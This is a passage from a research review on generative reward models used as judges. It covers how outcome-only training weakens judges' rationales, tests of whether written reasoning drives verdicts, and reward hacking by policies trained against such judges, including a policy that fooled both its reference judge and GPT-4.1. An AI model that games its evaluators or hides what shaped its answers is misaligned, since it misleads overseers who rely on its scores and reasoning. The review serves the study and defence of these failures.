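Some judges may learn to write poorly grounded reasons before any reinforcement learning, because they imitate arguments written after the winner was already known. A model can nearly always find something good to say about the winner, whether or not it was the deciding reason. Lai and colleagues had to use such after-the-fact rationales as references for most of their training data, because few datasets include rationales written by people.

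The evidence that this harms judges is weaker than the argument suggests. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge this way and got poor results, which they blamed on training text that the judge would not have written itself. Another of their experiments supports that explanation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on GPT-4 rationales that reached the right verdict. The resulting judge scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 67–69% and about 77% for versions trained on Llama's own rationales. GPT-4 wrote its rationales without seeing the labels, so another model's rationales can cause problems even when they weren't written to justify a given verdict.

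Writing rationales with the preferred answer already known can also help. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a reward model for image generation trained on rationales that were written for known preferences and passed a consistency check. When an image generator was trained on this model's scores, image quality rose with the reward, whereas with scalar rewards the images got visibly worse as the reward rose. However, these results concern image quality, and a rationale can help a model score well without giving the reasons people would give.

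Rationales written with the winner already known can't explain the declines in the three before-and-after experiments. The outcome-only judges in the MetaJudge and R-Align studies started from ordinary Qwen3 models and trained only on labels. In RightDiff, the model that wrote the example comparisons didn't see the labels. Chen and colleagues used the labels only afterwards, to discard examples with the wrong verdict.

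### How far the rationales declined

In the MetaJudge study, Wang and colleagues trained judges on HelpSteer3 with GRPO. They prompted the judges to list their reasons, most important first, and to be specific and avoid vagueness or repetition. The outcome-only reward did not enforce that instruction.

On the HelpSteer3 test pairs, rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211. Experts gave about 4.4 reasons per pair, and the judge went from finding about 1.1 of them to about 0.9. Consistency fell further on creative writing, which was not the focus of the training data, from 0.239 to 0.168. Rewards for correct verdicts rose about as fast as in a parallel run that also rewarded good reasons, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the decline.

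RightDiff found a larger decline. Chen and colleagues tested their model on HelpSteer3 pairs where the annotators agreed, using reference reasons that another Qwen model had extracted. Outcome-only training changed the results as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| Share of reference reasons found | 68.3% | 54.1% |
| Spurious correctness | 10.8% | 22.5% |

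Per 1,000 pairs, the judge gave six more correct verdicts, but correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from about 80 to 169. However, this judge had just learned to imitate comparisons written by a Qwen model, and a related model prepared the references. Some of the measured decline in the soundness of its reasons may therefore have occurred because the judge lost a style that happened to match the references.

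### Three classes of reason

Wang and colleagues sorted individual reasons into three classes to see how the rationales changed. An evidence-grounded reason cites something concrete, such as the location of an error. A criterion-grounded reason names a relevant standard but doesn't say where an answer falls short, as in "the code has a logical error". A generic or style reason could apply to almost anything, as in "Response B is more detailed".

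In the recipe example, the reason "B is topped with crushed peanuts, and the guest is allergic to them" is evidence-grounded, "B does not respect the guest's dietary needs" is criterion-grounded, and "A is more thoughtful" is generic. The criterion-grounded reason sounds expert and is true, but it doesn't show whether the judge detected the peanuts.

Before training, most of the model's reasons were evidence-grounded. Outcome-only training shifted them towards the other two classes. Evidence-grounded is a weaker standard than a grounded rationale, because the evidence doesn't have to matter to the user's request. "Only A gives a quantity for every ingredient" would count as evidence-grounded, although it has nothing to do with the allergy or the time limit.

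### Seven flaw tags

The team also had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven flaws. The examples here are invented, and assume that the judge has chosen the lentil soup, A:

| Flaw | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | Concerns format, length or tone | "A has a warmer tone." |
| Generic correctness | Says one answer is more correct, without evidence | "A is more accurate." |
| Generic relevance | Says one answer is more relevant, without pointing to anything in it | "A fits the request better." |
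| Single-sided praise | Praises one answer without comparing it with the other | "A gives a quantity for every ingredient." |
| Unfalsifiable | Nobody could confirm or refute it from the answers | "Guests will remember A." |
| Non sequitur | The conclusion doesn't follow | "A uses lentils, so its steps are easier to read." |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with another reason in the list | "B is unsafe for the guest", after "both dishes are safe". |

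Single-sided praise grew the most, from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Reasons about style alone and unfalsifiable reasons also became more common.

Wang and colleagues take the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. That is possible, but the tags apply only to the listed reasons, and a model can compare both answers in its earlier reasoning and then list only the winner's strengths. One-sided praise is also not always a bad reason. "A contains no peanuts" leaves out B, but it is close to the deciding fact.

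One of the team's before-and-after cases shows how much the judge's score depends on wording. A user wanted a list of moves for a video game character, and the experts faulted the losing answer for a missing section on unique abilities, inconsistent formatting, and a wrong name for the game's setting. Before training, the judge noted that the winner included the section on unique abilities, and it earned one of the three points. After outcome-only training, the judge wrote that the winner included all the required sections, and it scored zero. It also cited two real spelling mistakes, which were specific but not on the experts' list. The judge's reasons had become less specific overall, but the fall from 33% to zero overstates the change.

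In the other case, a user wanted to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain import lines. The outcome-only judge praised an answer for using the correct command-line option, although the experts said that no such option existed. The paper presents this as a result of the training, but the untrained judge had made the same mistake. The untrained judge had also earned some credit for commenting on the other answer's unofficial option, and the trained judge left that comment out. After training, the judge also began to praise the winning answer for being well organised and for anticipating "potential pitfalls".

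### Why one model got worse and another barely changed

Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on verdicts alone. They used PPO instead of GRPO, so the decline doesn't depend on GRPO's way of comparing judgments within a group. Each cell gives the figure before and after training:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% | 44.5% → 40.1% |
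| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 70.2% → 62.5% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% | 41.1% → 35.6% |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% | 39.5% → 40.4% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 62.4% → 66.1% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% | 34.1% → 33.5% |

The 14-billion-parameter model got clearly worse on all three benchmarks. The smaller model's rate of spurious correctness changed by at most about two points. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose enough that it gave more correct verdicts with sound reasons than before, even though the share with unsound reasons also rose slightly.

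Lai and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger model started with lower rates of spurious correctness, but after training the two models were within about three points of each other on every benchmark. One possible explanation is that outcome-only training pulls models towards a similar level of unsound reasoning, which would worsen a good judge more than a mediocre one. With only two models, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

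### Which causes the experiments isolate

The evidence is strongest for the role of the reward. All three teams also trained a judge whose reward depended on its reasons as well as its verdict, and left the rest of the set-up largely unchanged. In each case, this judge's reasons matched the references better than those of the judge rewarded only for its verdict. Reinforcement learning and the preference data therefore don't make the decline inevitable.

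The other explanations have less direct evidence. Li and colleagues repeat the argument about having only two possible verdicts to motivate their method, EnGRICH, but none of these studies varied the number of answers while keeping the task the same. To test the role of cues such as length and formatting, researchers could balance them between the winning and losing responses in the training pairs, then check whether outcome-only training still degrades the rationales.

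## Does the written reasoning determine the verdict?

A grounded rationale can still be unfaithful. The judge that cites the peanuts may have picked the soup only because it came first, and comparing its rationale with a human reference can't reveal this. The measurements from MetaJudge, R-Align and RM-NLHF therefore don't show whether the reasons affected the verdict.

### How to test a rationale

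Researchers have to intervene to test whether the written reasoning determines the verdict. They can cut the rationale short, force a verdict at that point, and compare it with the verdict after the full text. If the judge already picks the soup before it mentions peanuts, the verdict didn't depend on the remark about peanuts.

To test whether the reasoning determines the verdict, the reasoning has to be cut before the judge states its choice. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that write their reasoning first and then fill in a verdict field. By the time the judge reaches that field, it has already stated its choice in prose, and the verdict only copies it. Changing the sentence "A is therefore better" would nearly always change the verdict, but it wouldn't show why the judge wrote that sentence.

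Researchers can also replace the rationale, for example with one that praises the noodle response's clear steps, and see whether the verdict changes to match. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) runs a similar test on language models in general. It inserts a line of reasoning into a model's hidden thinking, checks whether an item that normally appears in the answer is now missing, and asks the model why. A second model classifies the reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. The paper reports that the inserted reasoning affects the answers but that the models' explanations don't disclose this.

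The most common test is to change the input and check whether the verdict changes. Researchers can remove the feature that the rationale cites, but more often they add a cue that should be irrelevant, such as a label naming an answer's author, and also check whether the rationale mentions it. This can reveal a hidden influence, but a judge that passes may have others that nobody tested for.

### What such tests have found for step-by-step reasoning

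Most of this work concerns models that answer questions rather than models that judge. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading hints in prompts and found that models such as GPT-3.5 followed the hints while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them.

Models trained to reason at length are better at acknowledging what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When this changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. The rate depends heavily on the cue. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer.

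DeepSeek-R1 was trained mainly with rewards for correct final answers. Chua and Evans suspect that this made its reasoning more faithful, because mentioning a relevant factor can help a model weigh it. Many GenRMs are trained with the same kind of reward. Outcome-only training could therefore make a judge's reasons less grounded without making them less faithful, though nobody has measured both properties in the same judge.

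Reasoning models still leave many influences on their answers out of their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, such as political views. When answers followed those leanings, all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than if a summary stated it. If judges behave similarly, length and formatting would be among the influences they are least likely to report, since the prompt doesn't list them as reasons to prefer an answer.

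A rationale may mention what influenced an answer without itself having caused that answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how each step in a model's solution to a mathematics problem affected the final answer. At each point in the solution, they sampled 50 fresh continuations and measured the share that reached the original final answer. They call a step consequential if it changes that share by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. One of these remarks had no effect, while the other, which uncovered a sign error, raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

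Solutions to harder problems more often contained at least one consequential step, and almost every solution to a contest problem had one. Suggesting an answer in the prompt made such steps less common. In a test on moral dilemmas, 58% of a small model's responses contained a consequential step without the suggestion and 15% with it, so when given a suggestion, the model had usually settled on its answer before it began to reason.

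A step can be necessary and still score zero on this measure, because a capable model would have written an equivalent step anyway. The measure therefore understates how much a model relies on its reasoning as a whole.

Du and colleagues also asked language models to identify the consequential steps by reading the text. Even the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task improved considerably on solutions with a wrong final answer, but remained poor on those with a right one. A meta-judge that reads a rationale has the same difficulty. It may recognise that the remark about peanuts is true and relevant, but it probably can't tell whether that remark changed the verdict.

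### Labels that judges follow but don't mention

Direct tests on judges are few and recent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges, found that none of the studies it covered on judges' self-explanations had tested whether those explanations were faithful.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added invented labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. In one test, the labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. They used 100 pairs of explanations written for lay readers and 100 pairs of creative texts. In the table below, "shift" is the change in how often the judge chose the first answer when its label changed from 1950 to 2025, and "mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the date.

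| Judge | Explanations: shift | Explanations: mentioned | Creative texts: shift | Creative texts: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the dates. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that no model it tested acknowledged any of the labels. Gemma and Qwen did mention the dates on explanations, but were still swayed by them.

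These results apply less directly to GenRMs than they seem to. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for two output fields, the selected answer and then the reason. If a judge fills them in that order, its written reason can't have influenced the verdict. A GenRM writes its reasons first, and might mention a date more often or rely on it less.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether making a judge commit to its evidence before giving a verdict reduces the influence of labels. They showed five small open models two summaries with the same content, labelled as written by a language model or an older summarising program. After the judge gave a verdict under false labels, they revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76–85% of cases, and a prompt to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped. Judges that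 first had to write notes with quoted passages, then score the summaries from those notes alone, changed their verdict in only 5–22% of cases.

Ties probably account for part of this large difference. When no labels were shown, judges using locked notes declared a tie in 82–94% of pairs, whereas the direct judges almost never did. A tie was the right verdict here, and a judge that has called one has less reason to switch when the labels change. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

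They also report that the explanations changed drastically under different labels even when the verdict stayed the same. They define drift as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2 and obtain values of about 0.75 to 0.81, which would require similarities of about −0.5 to −0.62. These values are hard to accept, because two explanations of the same pair of summaries should have a clearly positive similarity, however differently they are worded.

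People also write reasons for choices they didn't make. In an experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The human comments used as reference rationales may therefore also be partly after-the-fact justifications. They can still identify real flaws in an answer, but they are weaker evidence of why the annotator chose as they did.

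### Cutting the rationale to nothing

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran the closest thing to a truncation test on judges in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. They told five small open models to compare two answers and reply with a single character. For each pair, they recorded which verdict the model gave the higher probability as its first token. They then let the model write until it stopped or reached a length limit, and read the verdict from the text.

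When a judge gave its verdict first, the explanation that followed almost always defended it. One model never reversed its verdict in 300 pairs, and the others did so at rates between 2.8% and 5.5%.

On 924 pairs, all from the Qwen3 models, the judge would have begun with something other than a verdict in at least one of the two answer orders. When it was forced to give a verdict immediately, swapping the answers reversed that verdict in 89.7% of pairs, almost always because the judge picked whichever answer came first. When it wrote its reasoning first, swapping reversed the verdict in 47.5%. The reasoning therefore affected these verdicts and made them less dependent on position, but accuracy on these pairs was near chance with or without it.

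Over all pairs, accuracy before and after writing differed by less than one point in seven of the ten combinations of model, benchmark and verdict symbols, and by 6.7 points at most. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, by contrast, Qwen3 judges gained about five to eight points by reasoning at length. Villuri and colleagues switched long reasoning off and asked for one character, so their judges wrote only short explanations, and did so against instructions. A few hundred words of explanation may matter much less than a long attempt to solve the problem.

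### Three reward models trained on the same data

*Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot*, a paper presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, compares three reward models trained on the same critiques from UltraFeedback: a scalar model, a GenRM that gives only a score, and a GenRM that first writes out its reasoning against several criteria. The researchers made six superficial changes to a set of answers and had the models score them again.

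Five of the changes lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth, a small change of tone that added no information, raised only the reasoning GenRM's score, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an answer from the 50th to the 58th percentile.

Asking the reasoning GenRM whether an answer was written to game the score didn't help. After this check, it raised the scores of manipulated answers by 0.25 and those of genuine ones by 0.21. A small outside classifier, trained on about 1,400 examples, detected the manipulation with an AUROC of 0.973, meaning that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one 97.3% of the time. The reasoning GenRM's own score, used as a detector, had an AUROC of 0.420, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

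The gap between the classifier's AUROC of 0.973 and the GenRM's 0.420 is less striking given that the classifier was trained on examples of this kind of manipulation, while the GenRM was trained to score quality. The GenRM's value below 0.5 also adds little to the main result. If manipulated answers score slightly higher, a low score can't be used to detect them, and a rise of 0.20 standard deviations alone would give an AUROC of about 0.44.

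The paper concludes that the written criteria justify the score after the fact rather than produce it. The experiment doesn't test this, and its main result arguably suggests the opposite. If the reasoning had no influence on the score, adding it should not create a weakness that the score-only GenRM lacks. A simpler explanation is that the change of tone affected the critique, which then affected the score. Alternatively, learning to write critiques may have changed how the model reads answers, in which case the text itself might play no part. It would help separate these explanations to replace the critique of a manipulated answer with the critique of its original version and see whether the score falls back.

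The result also rests on one effect out of six, a small one, in models trained on a single dataset. The confidence interval suggests the effect is probably not due to chance, but reasoning does not always create weaknesses of this kind. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, evaluate sources, and switched reasoning on and off within the same model. The models gave specious numbers about as much credit as plausible ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

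### When the verdict needs the text

The best evidence that reasoning can determine a verdict comes from problems the judge has to work out. GenRMs gain most in mathematics and code. For example, when a Qwen3 judge had to count the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50, it chose correctly only with long reasoning. If the judge had fixed its verdict in advance and then just defended it, the calculation would not have helped.

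This evidence is still indirect, because switching reasoning on changes everything the model writes, and no one replaced the count with a wrong one to see whether the verdict changed. It does agree with Du and colleagues' finding that harder problems contain more consequential steps. A judge choosing between two friendly replies can form a preference without any intermediate result, so its written rationale could more easily have no effect on the verdict.

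Text in a judge's context can change its verdict, for better or worse. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers to factual questions were correct, with and without the reasoning of the model that had answered. In one set of questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them when it saw the answers alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, and its verdicts became more accurate. The reasoning came from another model, so this is not a test of a judge's own rationale, but it does show that weaker judges tend to accept a fluent argument.

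### Do the reasons help a human reviewer?

People who audit a GenRM by reading its rationales face the same risk. Experiments on this risk use AI assistants for fact-checking or exam questions, and studies of people reviewing preference judges' rationales are hard to find. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) surveyed older experiments on AI advice and found that explanations sometimes improved people's decisions but never made them more accurate than the AI alone. In some studies, providing an explanation raised trust regardless of its quality.

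Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran larger experiments at Google DeepMind. Paid raters checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers varied which parts of the AI's output the raters saw. They focused on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

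When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, the same display made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones, roughly cancelling the gain. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were correct 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, the latter about the same as the 61.5% for unaided raters. This was the only display that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with the AI's stated confidence lowered overall accuracy.

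An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had a more encouraging result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, more than the AI's 60%. The explanations even helped participants catch the AI's mistakes, although they still corrected only 47.5% of them, compared with 27.5% without explanations.

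One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while a factual claim has to be looked up. A GenRM's rationale can call for either kind of checking. Anyone can check whether an advertisement runs over 100 characters, but a reviewer who doesn't know the symptoms of sickle-cell disease has to look them up to assess a complaint about "vision loss". Readers who trust the system may skip that step. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more relied somewhat more on its explanations and somewhat less on the underlying evidence.

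## What happens when a language model is trained against such a judge?

A policy in training receives a judge's verdicts on hundreds of thousands of answers, while a human reviewer may read only a few dozen of the judge's rationales. Each verdict makes answers like the winning one slightly more likely. The policy never sees the rationales, but a poor reason that regularly decides the verdict still shapes what it learns. Suppose a judge chooses between recipes by looking for neatly numbered steps. It may do well on a benchmark, because careful cooks tend to number their steps. A policy trained on its verdicts will learn to number the steps, but it won't learn from them to leave out peanuts when a user asks for a recipe without them.

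In reward hacking, the policy's score from its judge keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. According to the paper, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the judge's training data, and in those answers the cues that used to accompany quality no longer do so.

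### How researchers measure reward hacking

Measuring real quality throughout a training run would take many human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large scalar reward model in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller scalar models on most of those labels, and then trained a policy against the small models. They could score the policy with the gold model as often as they liked. The gold model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

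The curve has a simple form when the policy isn't trained at all and the small model just picks the best of n answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. Then

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 brings d to 3 and the gold score down to 0.75. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d.

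Random errors alone would not normally cause the fall in true quality. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does, true quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that a decline requires either unusual noise or another kind of error. A systematic preference for the wrong thing is an obvious candidate, and repeated praise for format in a judge's rationales may be a sign of such a preference.

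A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a common precaution, had the same effect in their experiments as stopping early. At any given distance from that policy, the penalty did not improve the gold score. More preference data did help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies twice the divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

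Later studies use the same arrangement with generative judges and look for the point where the two scores diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a good reason to track how the gap changes over time instead of its size. A judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down, but can't make one curve fall while the other rises. But if the policy finds answers that fool both judges, both curves rise and tracking the gap won't detect the problem.

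### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges' accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on the standard benchmarks HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference.

For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy earned +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. An answer also earned −1 if it was longer than the fixed one by more than 60% for short answers or 40% for long ones, which left the policy little room to win by padding.

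The reward rose steadily under both judges. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks also rose, from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the average fell as training continued. Lai and colleagues don't report a final score for that run, but their published correlations imply one of about 54.8, little better than the untrained policy.

They attribute the difference to the judges' reasons, because RRM-32B had much higher rates of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. But the two judges also differ in size, starting model and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. The experiment shows that equally accurate judges can produce very different policies, but it doesn't establish that the judges' reasons caused the difference.

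The improvement under Qwen3-14B was also uneven. It came entirely from three tests of general conversation, including a rise from 26.5 to 51.0 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the answers. On the other five tests, which cover mathematics, science, code and following precise instructions, the policy lost between 0.3 and 3.5 points.

Lai and colleagues then compared seven judges. On HelpSteer3, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of 0.366 with the quality of the policy trained on its verdicts. Its fidelity score, which counts only correct verdicts with a passing rationale, had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

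Seven judges are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for the fidelity score, so the intervals overlap. The judges also aren't independent. Lai and colleagues trained four of them: the two R-Align judges, which were trained to give better reasons, and two outcome-only judges for comparison. All seven judges except RRM-32B derive from the same two Qwen3 models.

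Most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six judges, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide within one family of judges but failed on the only judge from outside it. It may be less reliable for a developer choosing among judges from different sources, but one example can't show how often it fails.

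### The Meta and Yale study

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, controlled the judges' training more closely. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length about each answer and scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these judgments, so every judge was taught the same standard.

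The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score alone. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first imitated the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

so a prediction three points off still earned 0.89, and a malformed one earned −1. This second stage mainly cured the judges of broken output, which fell from 5–10% of judgments to under 1%.

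Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies then each trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge both scored the policies on 1,000 new requests.

Training against non-reasoning judges gave much the same result as Gao and colleagues had found for scalar models. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then collapsed. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing policies for moving away from the starting policy, using the 14-billion-parameter judge, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the collapse.

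Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did less well and eventually declined. By the reference judge's scores alone, the larger reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### High scores for replies that didn't help

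Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 replies from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy no longer did what users asked. It had learned a strategy for writing replies that judges still rated highly, and it used that strategy in all 100.

The instructions for the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, already told it to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor, because early trials had produced such answers. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, eventually targeting this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it. The paper prints the judge's reasoning for one unhelpful reply. The reasoning is orderly and addresses the right questions, but it wrongly concludes that the reply handled the request correctly and was not adversarial, and the judge gave the reply a 9.

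The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the requests differ from those in the training data. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The Llama policy has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), and just below o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical requests. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different starting models.

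A smaller experiment used pairwise judges. The judge compared eight answers to each prompt against one another, and each answer's reward was its share of wins. This made training about six times slower. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the policy trained with it learned to hack it. The reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%, and its policy reached 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. This policy had also learned to exploit the GPT-4.1 judge, which tended to misread the user's request and then mark the other answer down for not meeting it.

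### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out why the reference judge rated some policies so highly. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge and 0 means chance:

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
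| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning trained by GRPO only | 85.1 | Stay low or collapse |
| 8B, reasoning trained by GRPO only | 86.0 | Stay low or collapse |

Learning from the reference judge's reasoning mattered most. Judges trained only on a reward for the right score also wrote out their reasoning, but policies hacked them much as they hacked the non-reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with the reference judge as closely as the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning, but the policies trained against the two turned out quite differently. As with the judges that failed here, the reinforcement learning for most of the GenRMs described so far rewarded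 only the verdict.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason with low, medium or high effort, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate each. These judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained against the low-effort judge hacked it most severely. Policies trained against the medium-effort judge were better, but on average still worse than those trained against the high-effort judge.

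Rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular request, did not substitute for reasoning. Gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used it both in training and when scoring the policies. This raised agreement by two points, but the policies still hacked the judge. A rubric can also fail when the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy beat its starting model when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when similar judges compared the answers without one. The policy had got worse at things that rubrics can leave out, such as relevance, factual precision and brevity.

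Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning may be critical, but their results also support a less encouraging reading. A judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may also learn its blind spots, and a policy that exploits these will score higher with both judges. A judge trained without that reasoning has different blind spots, and the reference judge can mark down a policy that exploits them. On this reading, the reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b more closely but were no better at judging what users want. GPT-4.1's similar mistakes suggest that many language models share some of these blind spots.

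The choice of reference judge matters here. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b's rate of spurious correctness was more than three times that of GPT-5 with thinking. Nobody has repeated the Meta and Yale experiment with a reference judge whose reasons are more reliable.

### A contrary result from creative writing

More accurate reasoning judges don't always train policies that score better, even when a reference judge does the scoring. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of short stories. Their reference judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes and gave verdicts without reasons. They used its labels to train smaller judges, some to reason before judging and others to answer immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs.

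In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against an answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge than the policy trained against a reasoning judge. The average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of direct comparisons. Policies trained against reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for the others.

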